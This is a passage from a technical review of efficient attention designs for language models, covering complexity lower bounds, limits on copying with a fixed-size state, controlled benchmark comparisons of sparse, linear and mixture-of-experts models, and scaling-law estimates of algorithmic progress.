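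A single full-attention head, by contrast, can detect such a pair. Alman and Yu set the score of two documents to −3 ln(n) times their dot product. Before rescaling, a pair with no key word in common then gets a weight of 1, and any other pair gets at most n⁻³. Each document's value is its number of key words, and an extra empty document keeps the sum of the weights, which the rescaling divides by, from falling below 1. With 1,000 documents and 30 key words, the output for a document is at least 0.00099 if it has an orthogonal partner and at most 0.00003 if it doesn't, so a small network after the attention head can easily distinguish the two cases.

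### Approximating attention

A substitute for attention might not need to match it exactly. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2023) contains some of the earliest proofs that attention needs quadratic time, and in the same year Josh Alman and Zhao Song found a sharp threshold for when faster approximation is possible. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, explain that if queries and keys have about log n entries and those entries are small enough, algorithms can compute attention almost exactly in nearly linear time. Once the entries reach a size of about √(log n), Alman and Song's theorem rules out any truly subquadratic algorithm with an error below n^(−C), for some constant C. But C could be very large, so the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of n⁻¹⁰⁰, which no user would notice.

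Haverbeck and colleagues close that gap, again assuming SETH. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. They prove that no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every input.

They also prove a version that bears directly on sparse attention. When a small set of keys receives a substantial share of the attention, no method can guarantee finding such a set in truly sublinear time per token, even if the software first spends any polynomial amount of time organising the KV cache. DSA, MSA, CSA and hybrids with full-attention layers fall outside this theorem because their work per token still grows in proportion to the context length. The theorem does cover search trees such as the one in Latent Sparse Attention, so if its assumption holds, such a tree will miss the keys that matter on some inputs.

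Faster algorithms for exact attention exist, but their advantage depends on the vectors having few dimensions. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows as n^(2−2/(k+1)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of tokens and k is half the number of dimensions, rounded down. For two or three dimensions, that is nearly linear. For a head with 128 dimensions, the exponent is 1.97, which would reduce the running time by a factor of about 1.5 at a million tokens. The factors the formula omits would probably outweigh that saving many times over.

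### After the refutation of SETH

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently released algorithms that solve SAT, for any fixed clause length, in 2^o(N) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than N. This refuted both the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns clauses of three conditions, and SETH. Theorems that assume SETH now establish nothing as they stand, so it matters which assumption each proof uses.

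| Work | What it excludes in truly subquadratic time | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* | Computing attention | SETH |
| Alman and Song | Attention with an error below n^(−C) | SETH |
| Alman and Yu | Finding the most or least similar documents | SETH or the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture |
| Haverbeck and colleagues | Any useful guarantee for approximate attention | SETH |
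| Huang and Chen | Near-exact attention, even with vectors that lengthen very slowly as n grows | Orthogonal Vectors conjecture |

According to the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, no truly subquadratic algorithm finds an orthogonal pair among n vectors whose dimension is a large enough multiple of log n. SETH implies this conjecture, but nobody has proved the converse. Refuting SETH therefore removes a reason to believe the conjecture without disproving it.

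Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that the conjecture is still open and that the new SAT algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors. The reduction turns formulas into vectors, and the reverse is harder. The natural way to write an arbitrary list of vectors as a formula needs longer clauses as the list grows, but Zhou notes that OpenAI's guarantee is for a fixed clause length. For vectors of length c·log n, the best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its advantage disappears as c grows.

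The theorems of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues probably still hold under the weaker assumption. Both start from the problem of finding an approximately closest pair of vectors. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved that this problem has a truly subquadratic algorithm if and only if Orthogonal Vectors does. Huang and Chen, whose paper appeared after the refutation, rely directly on the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture.

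But the conjecture looks less secure than it did a year ago. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) lists other central hypotheses that were refuted within weeks of each other, all by algebraic algorithms, and refutes one more with a result almost entirely due to AI. The hyperclique hypothesis had supported the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors for moderately long vectors. In the conjecture's favor, Chukhin proves without any assumption that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly n² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors. This is only weak evidence against an algebraic algorithm, because such circuits need exponentially many gates just to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

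Theorists have begun to look for replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm as fast as 2^(N^(1−ε)). This can restore many other lower bounds but not a quadratic one, because an n^1.9 algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would only yield a 2^(0.95N) algorithm for SAT, and faster ones are already known. Zhou instead assumes that a special family of formulas, with clauses that lengthen as N grows, requires nearly exhaustive search. This would restore the quadratic bound for somewhat longer vectors, but the assumption is only a few months old.

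None of this provides a faster way to compute attention, and so far it has no practical benefit even for SAT. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

### Copying with a fixed-size state

The limit on linear attention can be proved without relying on an unproven hypothesis. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. If a model has to reproduce any one of more than 2^b possible texts, at least two of them must leave it in the same state. It will then write the same continuation for both, so at least one copy will be wrong. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for models with a fixed-size state and shows that a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings. The transformer can do this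 by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and writing the token that followed them.

A linear-attention layer of realistic size might have 32 heads, each with a state of 128 × 128 16-bit numbers. The layer holds 32 × 16,384 × 16 ≈ 8.4 million bits, or about a megabyte. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries up to 17 bits, so the layer cannot reliably copy more than about 490,000 random tokens. Each token beyond that divides the best possible chance of a perfect copy by 131,072. A model with 45 such layers could in principle copy up to about 22 million tokens.

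Actual models fail on much shorter texts. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet usually failed to find a random identifier in 4,000 tokens of text, less than a hundredth of the single-layer bound. This comparison understates the gap, because the model had to remember only the identifier and not the filler around it. An identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits takes 128 bits, and the layer described above has room for 65,536 such identifiers.

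The layer is therefore limited by the number of keys it can store without interference, not by the number of bits. Each head can hold 128 such keys, so the layer's 32 heads can hold at most 4,096, and only if no two heads store the same thing. That limit is much closer to the lengths at which models start to fail.

By the same count, compressed attention, whose cache keeps growing with the text, could in principle store the text exactly. An HCA entry in DeepSeek-V4 has 512 numbers, or 4,096 bits at 8 bits each, while the 128 tokens it replaces carry at most 2,176 bits. Any detail the layer loses therefore comes from how it has learned to merge tokens.

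### What linear layers can do that transformers may not

Fixed-depth transformers have difficulty with tasks that require updating a record many times in sequence. Alman and Yu cite earlier proofs that transformers cannot model certain periodic patterns. They also cite a construction that lets transformers simulate any finite-state machine, but the number of layers required grows with the logarithm of the text length.

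The delta rule can handle some of these tasks in one layer. Suppose a head's state S holds the values 40, 55 and 70 in three slots, and the next token is an instruction to swap the first two. If the key k is (1, −1, 0)/√2, the new value is zero and β = 2, the updated state is S(I − 2kkᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. The slots then hold 55, 40 and 70. Later instructions can swap other pairs, and the record stays correct after any number of swaps, apart from rounding errors.

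This construction requires β to reach 2, so the version of Gated DeltaNet described earlier, which keeps β between 0 and 1, cannot use it. The layer can weaken or erase what it has stored along a key, but it cannot reverse its sign, which it would need to do to perform a swap.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track such swaps for every text length, but this depends on another conjecture. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can, and most theorists expect that these circuits cannot track arbitrary reshufflings of five objects. A transformer can avoid the problem by writing out the new order after each swap, which also leaves a record that an overseer can read, whereas a suitable linear layer can track the order without writing anything.

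Hybrid models can combine both abilities. For example, a prompt might contain a long contract with five clauses, followed by thousands of instructions to swap them and a request to quote the clause now in third place. The model's linear layers could track the order, and its full attention layers could retrieve the exact wording.

### Worst cases and ordinary text

All these theorems concern what a model can do on every possible input, and the proofs rely on unusual inputs. Vectors built from a hard SAT formula may contain a single orthogonal pair among n² candidates, with nothing to indicate where it is. The word "Supplier" in a contract, however, points fairly clearly to its definition. Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that fast approximations have to exploit such structure, and acknowledge that these methods can work well on typical inputs. Ordinary prose is also easier to store than random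 tokens. If a good code needs 4 bits per token instead of 17, the single-layer copying bound rises from 490,000 tokens to about 2.1 million.

Whether an algorithm is quadratic or truly subquadratic also matters little at the lengths people use. An algorithm that took n^1.99 steps would contradict the conditional theorems, but at a million tokens it would save only about 13% compared with n². MSA is quadratic, and so consistent with the theorems, and it saves more than 96% at the same length.

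## Controlled comparisons of efficient and standard models

The proofs above concern worst cases. To measure what an efficient design loses on ordinary tasks, researchers can train two models with the same data and number of parameters, changing only the attention mechanism. Training such pairs is expensive, so researchers more often convert a trained model to an efficient design and compare it with the original, or make its attention sparse at inference without further training. Developers ran most of these tests on their own designs and chose the tasks and competing methods themselves.

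### Training with sparse attention from the start

In one of the largest matched comparisons, Lai and colleagues at MiniMax trained three mixture-of-experts models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens each. The baseline used grouped-query attention, a common form of full attention in which several heads share keys and values. The second model switched to MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and was converted to MSA over the remaining 400 billion.

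| Test | Full attention | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| VisualWebBench (web page images) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| RULER at 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

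RULER is a set of synthetic tasks in which a model must find or combine items hidden in a long text. The sparse models score about as well as the baseline overall, but differences of a few points in the table are inconclusive. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The 13-point gain on web page images is more likely to reflect variation between training runs than an effect of sparse attention, and only one run of each kind was done.

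Most of these tests also barely exercise MSA's token selection, because MSA reads up to 2,048 tokens and so reads all of any shorter prompt. Equal scores on short exam questions are evidence that sparse training didn't damage general learning, but not that the indexer finds the right tokens. The results at 128,000 tokens, where MSA reads one token in 64, are a better test of the indexer. After another 140 billion tokens of long-context training, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 against 46.5 on HELMET, a benchmark with more realistic long documents. Within HELMET, it scored 2.1 points lower than full attention on ranking and using retrieved passages, and 2.4 points higher on learning from examples in the prompt.

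MiniMax measured MSA's headline speedups at a million tokens, where MSA reads one token in 512. The published quality comparison stops at an eighth of that length. Lai and colleagues list a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

They also tested whether choosing tokens by content helps. In a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, they replaced the indexer with a fixed rule that read the first block and the most recent tokens, with the same budget. This model predicted the text of agent tasks worse than MSA did throughout training.

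Kubicek and colleagues compared more designs at a much smaller scale. They trained five hybrid models of about 0.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000, then on 12 billion tokens in sequences of 128,000. In every model, three quarters of the layers were Gated DeltaNet and the rest were attention layers. Only the attention layers differed between models. Each sparse version attended to about 2,560 tokens, or one in 51 at the full sequence length.

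| Attention layers | HellaSwag (common sense) | Loss at 128,000 tokens | RULER at 4,000 | RULER at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 45.6 | 1.085 | 53.9 | 34.7 |
| Latent Sparse Attention, trained from the start | 45.5 | 1.085 | 52.2 | 32.2 |
| Native Sparse Attention (scores every block) | 45.8 | 1.117 | 39.4 | 19.2 |
| PISA (searches a tree of blocks) | 45.5 | 1.100 | 56.2 | 14.6 |
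| Sliding window | 45.2 | 1.154 | 26.7 | 3.0 |

The five models have almost identical common-sense scores, and their losses stayed within 0.004 of one another during the short-sequence stage. Yet their scores on RULER at 128,000 tokens range from 3.0 to 34.7. Loss is a poor guide to retrieval even at full length. PISA's loss is only 1.4% above that of full attention, but its RULER score is less than half as high, and it retrieves less than Native Sparse Attention despite having a lower loss. Most tokens in a document are predictable from nearby text, so failing to find distant facts barely raises the average loss. A forecast based on loss alone could miss a large difference in how well two models use long documents.

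*Kimi Linear* provides the most favourable comparison for linear attention. Moonshot trained models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens with an identical recipe. The hybrid, with three linear layers for each full-attention layer, scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 47.2 for full attention. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, it scored 84.3 against 81.3. MMLU-Pro questions are short, so the hybrid's advantage there must come from something other than lower compute use on long contexts. One possible source is the delta rule's ability to update a record in place, but these scores can't confirm that.

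### Converting a finished model

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025 to test DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). It built the model by adding the indexer to V3.1-Terminus and kept the post-training the same. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss on short or long tasks. In the release, scores on the mathematics competitions rose from 88.4 to 89.3 for AIME 2025 but fell from 86.1 to 83.6 for HMMT, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 21.7 to 19.8. DeepSeek attributed the drops to shorter reasoning and reported that they disappeared in intermediate versions that generated about as many tokens as V3.1-Terminus.

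Outside tests gave similar results. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories. In ChatbotArena, where users vote between anonymous answers, the two models had nearly equal ratings in November 2025. These tests are better evidence than DeepSeek's own table because DeepSeek didn't write them. However, the comparison isn't fully controlled. The sparse model received about 946 billion tokens of extra training, which could have hidden a small loss in performance, and no matching full-attention model received the same training.

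With the release, DeepSeek cut its prices from $0.56 to $0.28 per million new input tokens and from $1.68 to $0.42 per million output tokens. The new rates also applied to short requests, for which DSA saves little, so the cut reflects DeepSeek's average costs and pricing policy rather than the saving at any particular length.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V3.2 in which groups of layers shared one indexer's selection of tokens. With one indexer for every eight layers, the changes on three long-context benchmarks were all within the margin of error. With one for every 32, which leaves about two in the whole model, scores fell by 2.7 points on LongBench, 8.6 on RULER and 29.8 on LongBench v2, whose questions require more reasoning over longer documents. Retraining the indexers reduced the loss on LongBench v2 to 5.2 points, but the RULER score was still down by 6.4.

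Conversion can work with much less training than DeepSeek's, which took hundreds of billions of tokens. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) converted two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in about 600 training steps. Their method, RTPurbo, relies on the fact that most attention heads mainly use nearby text. To find the exceptions, they put the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much attention each head paid from the second copy to the first. The top 15% of heads kept access to the whole context, while the others kept access only to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192.

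The 15% also began selecting which tokens to read during text generation. A small indexer estimates the attention weights, and each head reads as many tokens as it needs to cover 90% of the total weight. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the converted model scored 85.5, compared with 86.2 for the original. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, both versions solved 26 of 30 problems, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens. At a million tokens, one attention layer ran 9.4 times faster when processing a prompt but only twice as fast when generating text.

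The flexible budget was essential. When Zhou and colleagues instead limited each head to 4,096 tokens, the RULER score at 64,000 tokens fell to 70.5. A fixed limit can be too small because the number of tokens a head needs varies widely. In their example, two tokens received 96.6% of a head's attention for a question about one hidden fact. For the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, the head needed about 8,000 tokens to cover 90% of its attention, and the 4,096 tokens with the most attention covered only about 75%. DSA and MSA work with fixed budgets half that size, which suggests that during their long training, the rest of the model learns to concentrate its attention or to do without what the budget leaves out.

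Kubicek and colleagues changed even less, freezing the original model and training only the new indexer, on 352 million tokens. The converted version of Qwen-3.8-27B, a full-attention model, stayed within 5 points of the original on long-context tests up to a million tokens, where it read about one token in 230. At ten million tokens, it scored 63.9 on RULER, against the original's 59.9. It also scored 29.1 against 19.8 on PaperTrail, a test that hides invented facts in a large collection of scientific papers and asks questions that require connecting those facts.

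Sparse attention may have helped there by excluding irrelevant text, since ten million tokens is far beyond the length the model was built for. But the RULER comparison at that length used only 20 prompts for each of 13 tasks, so chance could easily account for a 4-point difference. GLM-5.3-Flash already used sparse attention, and its converted version scored up to 8 points below the original between two and five million tokens. The tree version of the search lost more, scoring 55.8 on RULER at ten million tokens compared with 66.8 for the flat version.

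### Sparse attention without training

A model can also skip tokens without having been trained to do so. In *Token Sparse Attention*, Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B while it processed prompts. At 128,000 tokens, attention ran 1.36 times faster and the score on RULER fell from 74.2 to 73.7. They applied the method only to the half of the layers whose representations changed least, because applying it to every layer caused substantial losses. When they combined it with a second sparse method for more speed, the average on another benchmark, InfiniteBench, fell by less than two points, but the score for looking up values in a long list of keys fell from 55.2 to 46.8.

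A common method is to read the k tokens with the highest scores, as DSA does. In *vAttention*, Desai, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue that even a perfect choice of k tokens can give a poor result. Reading only the top tokens is nearly exact when a few tokens dominate, but when thousands matter a little, leaving them out changes the sum, and a random sample of them gives a better estimate. Their method reads the top tokens plus a random sample of the rest, and it matched full attention while reading as few as one token in 20.

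In *Stratified Sparse Attention*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) pushed the sparsity further. Their method also combines top tokens with a sample, but it samples tokens with higher estimated scores more often and corrects the weights accordingly. The table compares it with a practical top-k method that uses approximate scores, and with an ideal one that computes every exact score and so saves no work.

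| Model and test | Tokens read | Full attention | Practical top-k | Ideal top-k | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard RULER tasks, 128,000 tokens | 1 in 50 | 71.3 | 39.7 | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B, same test | 1 in 50 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 75.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, same test | 1 in 50 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AIME 2025 | 1 in 20 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 55.4 | 63.5 |
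| Qwen3.5-9B, AIME 2025 | 1 in 50 | 66.3 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AIME 2025 | 1 in 100 | 66.3 | 28.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |

The two older designs lose a lot on retrieval, even with the ideal choice of tokens. Qwen3.5-9B loses nothing there, perhaps because three quarters of its layers are linear and the sparsity doesn't apply to them. On AIME, though, it drops by 18 points with ideal top-k selection at the same 50-fold sparsity, a loss that retrieval tests alone would miss. In these problems the prompt is short and the model writes up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. At that length, selecting one token in 50 keeps about 650 tokens, and each slightly wrong step becomes part of the text that later steps depend on.

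Sampling recovers much of the loss, but a gap of 6.5 points remains at 50-fold sparsity and almost 15 points at 100-fold. Surprisingly, at 5-fold sparsity, one of the mildest settings, the stratified method scored 61.0 on AIME, below both vAttention and the practical top-k method.

### Memory and reasoning in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models keep the full context, so their losses must have another cause. If reasoning depends on the amount of computation per token, adding experts should improve reasoning less than recall.

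In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) trained families of models on 125 billion tokens each, varying the total parameters, the active parameters and the number of experts per token. On trivia questions, accuracy kept rising with total parameters. On school mathematics, it levelled off and sometimes fell, although the training loss was still improving. Among models with the same loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned better. Neither later reinforcement learning nor extra compute at inference changed the pattern.

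They attribute part of the effect to the amount of data per parameter. Adding experts while keeping the dataset fixed leaves fewer training tokens for each parameter, and this shortage hurt reasoning more than recall. A developer with plenty of data may therefore be able to use very sparse models without the same loss in reasoning.

The earlier *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It proves that a somewhat wider dense model can solve some graph problems that no number of narrow experts can. But a mixture of experts can memorise facts about as well as a dense model with the same total parameters. In the paper's experiments, adding experts without changing the number of active parameters kept improving recall, while reasoning levelled off.

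These experiments used small models. Today's strongest open models are mixtures of experts that reason well, which is consistent with Nakamura and colleagues' result because it concerns how to divide a fixed budget. The result means that a very sparse model's total parameters, and even its training loss, can overstate how well it reasons relative to a denser model.

### Looped models at equal compute

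The results of comparing looped transformers with conventional ones depend heavily on what the researchers hold equal. ByteDance reports that its looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match conventional models with up to 12 billion. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so the larger version needs roughly as much compute per token as a conventional model with 10 billion parameters, and compared with a model of that size it mostly saves memory.

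*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with a standard baseline at equal compute. The baseline had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The looped models stored fewer layers and repeated them to reach 24 steps, for example by running 12 layers twice or 4 layers six times. All were trained on the same 250 billion tokens.

The looped models had higher loss than the baseline and did clearly worse on questions that require remembered facts. They came much closer to the baseline on mathematical word problems, despite having as little as a sixth of its layer weights. Mixture-of-experts models show the opposite pattern, doing relatively better on remembered facts than on mathematical word problems. Both kinds of model can therefore have different strengths from a standard model with the same loss.

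### Which tasks fail first, and at what sparsity

In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot and colleagues (2025) made one of the broadest comparisons of training-free sparse attention, without promoting a design of their own. They varied the method, sparsity, model size and text length. Even moderate sparsity often caused a significant loss on at least one task, and no method was best in all cases. Models tolerated more sparsity when generating text than when reading the prompt, and during generation larger models tolerated more than smaller ones. For very long texts, a large model with highly sparse attention outperformed a small model with full attention at the same compute.

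Zhou and colleagues' results show how uneven the losses can be. The table gives scores for the same model on some RULER tasks at 64,000 tokens. Quest reads selected blocks, SnapKV permanently discards tokens that recent text hasn't used, and MInference and FlexPrefill skip some of the attention computation while reading the prompt.

| Method | One hidden fact | One fact among many similar ones | Several values for one key | Most common words | Following a chain of variables |
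|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 99.7 | 97.6 | 65.3 | 96.8 |
| Quest | 87.9 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 36.6 | 94.8 |
| SnapKV | 98.7 | 94.0 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 90.0 |
| MInference | 86.5 | 40.1 | 81.1 | 61.8 | 83.5 |
| FlexPrefill | 100 | 97.6 | 55.5 | 51.0 | 92.7 |
| RTPurbo, fixed 4,096 tokens | 76.5 | 50.7 | 97.6 | 59.9 | 69.6 |
| RTPurbo, flexible budget | 99.9 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 94.6 |

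FlexPrefill finds a single fact every time but loses more than 40 points when one key has several values. In RTPurbo, a fixed budget has the opposite effect, and the model can still find several values but fails half the time to find one fact among similar ones. Finding the most common words requires evidence from the whole text, and no method beats full attention on it. At longer lengths, Kubicek and colleagues found that every method, including full attention, dropped most on retrieval among many similar keys and on counting common words.

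The sparsity level at which these abilities disappear varies with the model's training, its selection method and the task. Models trained for sparse attention, such as the converted MSA model and V3.2, read one token in 64 at 128,000 tokens with no clear overall loss. Llama-3.1-8B, without such training, lost between 15 and 32 points on hard retrieval when it read one in 50. The small models with Native Sparse Attention and PISA were trained with sparsity from the start and read about the same share, but still lost 15 to 20 points because their selection methods were less precise. On long reasoning, a model converted to sparse attention without training for it already shows a loss at one token in 20 with top-k selection. With better sampling, the loss becomes serious between one in 50 and one in 100.

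### MiniMax's reversal and the limits of small tests

MiniMax has adopted efficient attention, abandoned it and adopted it again. MiniMax-01, released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, used seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and the company's reasoning model M1 kept that design. M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. It keeps the savings from mixture of experts, with 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters active, but gives up the savings from efficient attention.

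Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that efficient attention could not yet reliably beat full attention in a production system. While developing MiniMax-01, MiniMax had relied on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, where the hybrid matched full attention. At larger scale, the hybrid showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several separate pieces of information. MiniMax then built smaller tests that tracked this weakness, but could not be sure that they would still predict the results of larger models.

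Sun also gives practical reasons. Linear attention was sensitive to low numerical precision, and its software for reusing stored prompts and speeding up generation was less mature than that for full attention, so much of the theoretical saving would have been lost in practice.

*Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* (jianyuh, 2026) describes extensive experiments in which MiniMax also tried a sliding-window hybrid for M2. Sun reports that performance got noticeably worse as the context grew, which ruled the design out for agents. The heads that retrieve distant text had formed early in pretraining, and continued training could hardly change them. RTPurbo later made a similar conversion work by leaving such heads unchanged, but on a 30-billion-parameter model. It is unknown whether that would have been enough for M2.

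Many readers took the announcement as a judgment on efficient attention in general. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected that MiniMax had not said that. tscholak's team was building hybrid models and so had a stake in the matter, but this reading fits Sun's statement that the company was still working on the problem.

In 2026 MiniMax released M3 with MSA. Lai and colleagues say the reason was the growing needs of agents, which work on whole code repositories or over hundreds of steps and so require contexts for which full attention is too expensive to offer. MSA also reuses much of the existing software, which avoids some of the old practical difficulties. It keeps exact access to distant text, unlike the linear layers and fixed windows that MiniMax had rejected.

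The episode suggests why equal scores from small models can mislead. A comparison can show that an efficient model has lost an ability only if the full-attention model has that ability. The 0.5-billion-parameter model with full attention scored 34.7 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, so a comparison with it was very unlikely to reveal a deficit in connecting distant facts over many steps. Tests on small models can also overstate the harm from sparse attention, since Nawrot and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more sparsity during generation.

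The evidence for MSA has the same kind of gap. By the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens took about 16 times as much compute as training each model in the MSA comparison. The comparison also covers only models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and use in agents for future work. DeepSeek's comparison of V3.2-Exp with its predecessor is still the best full-scale evidence on learned selection, because V3.2-Exp had gone through post-training and the two models were closely matched. No equally close comparison exists at that scale for the linear hybrids now used in large released models.

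## Scaling experiments and estimates of algorithmic progress

Most of the comparisons above measure the gap between two designs at one model size. Forecasters also need to know whether that gap grows or shrinks in larger training runs, so researchers train each design with many amounts of compute and fit a curve to the results.

### Shifting a scaling law or steepening it

The fitted curve is a scaling law. A common form is

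L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, the prediction error that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The simpler formula of Kaplan and colleagues leaves E out. On a chart with logarithmic axes, L − E falls along a straight line, and α is its steepness.

A design that only lowers A shifts the line down, while one that raises α makes it steeper. Setting the losses of an old design (1) and a new one (2) equal gives the compute-equivalent gain, where C is the compute used to train the new model:

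gain = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If α₂ is larger, the gain grows as a power of compute. For example, if α₂/α₁ − 1 is 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute doubles the gain.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The transformer is the best-studied case of a steeper slope. Before 2017, most neural language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on 230 language models from before and after the switch to transformers. They estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling about every eight months. They attributed a factor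 of seven to the switch, or about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They started with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

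| Modern component | Older equivalent | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising each sub-layer's input | Normalising its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Encoding position by rotating queries and keys | Adding a fixed wave pattern to each token | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

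Even these modest figures overstate the combined effect. The separate gains for four of the changes multiply to 3.55-fold, but when the team reversed all four at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold. Developers tune components to work together, so an old component can reduce efficiency more in a new model than it did in the model it came from.

The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied this by factors from the literature of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenization. The product is about 76, far short of 22,000.

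They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM, on the same web text in sequences of 128 tokens. The fitted exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute cut the reducible loss by 19% and 14% respectively. A transformer with most of the 2017 components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, at 0.089. The refinements since 2017 had mostly lowered the loss for a given amount of compute, while the switch from LSTM to transformer had made the loss fall faster as compute grew.

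Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The two recipes hardly differ in small runs, but in large ones the older recipe trains models on far too little data.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute frontier of 2023, the extrapolated gain is a factor of 352 from switching from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6 from scale-independent refinements, which multiply to about 3,360. An earlier version of the analysis, in their conference abstract, gives 6,930. In both versions, scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the gain, measured logarithmically. The revised total leaves a factor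 of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data, improvements nobody has catalogued, or errors in the exponents.

The switch to transformers now accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain instead of 20%. In the 2024 model, efficiency rose steadily and by the same factor at every scale. But each year's models also used more compute, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM would have looked like a steady flow of new inventions.

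Gundlach and colleagues show how much estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all with the same design. The models' efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at the assumed factor of 2 when measured against dense transformers.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

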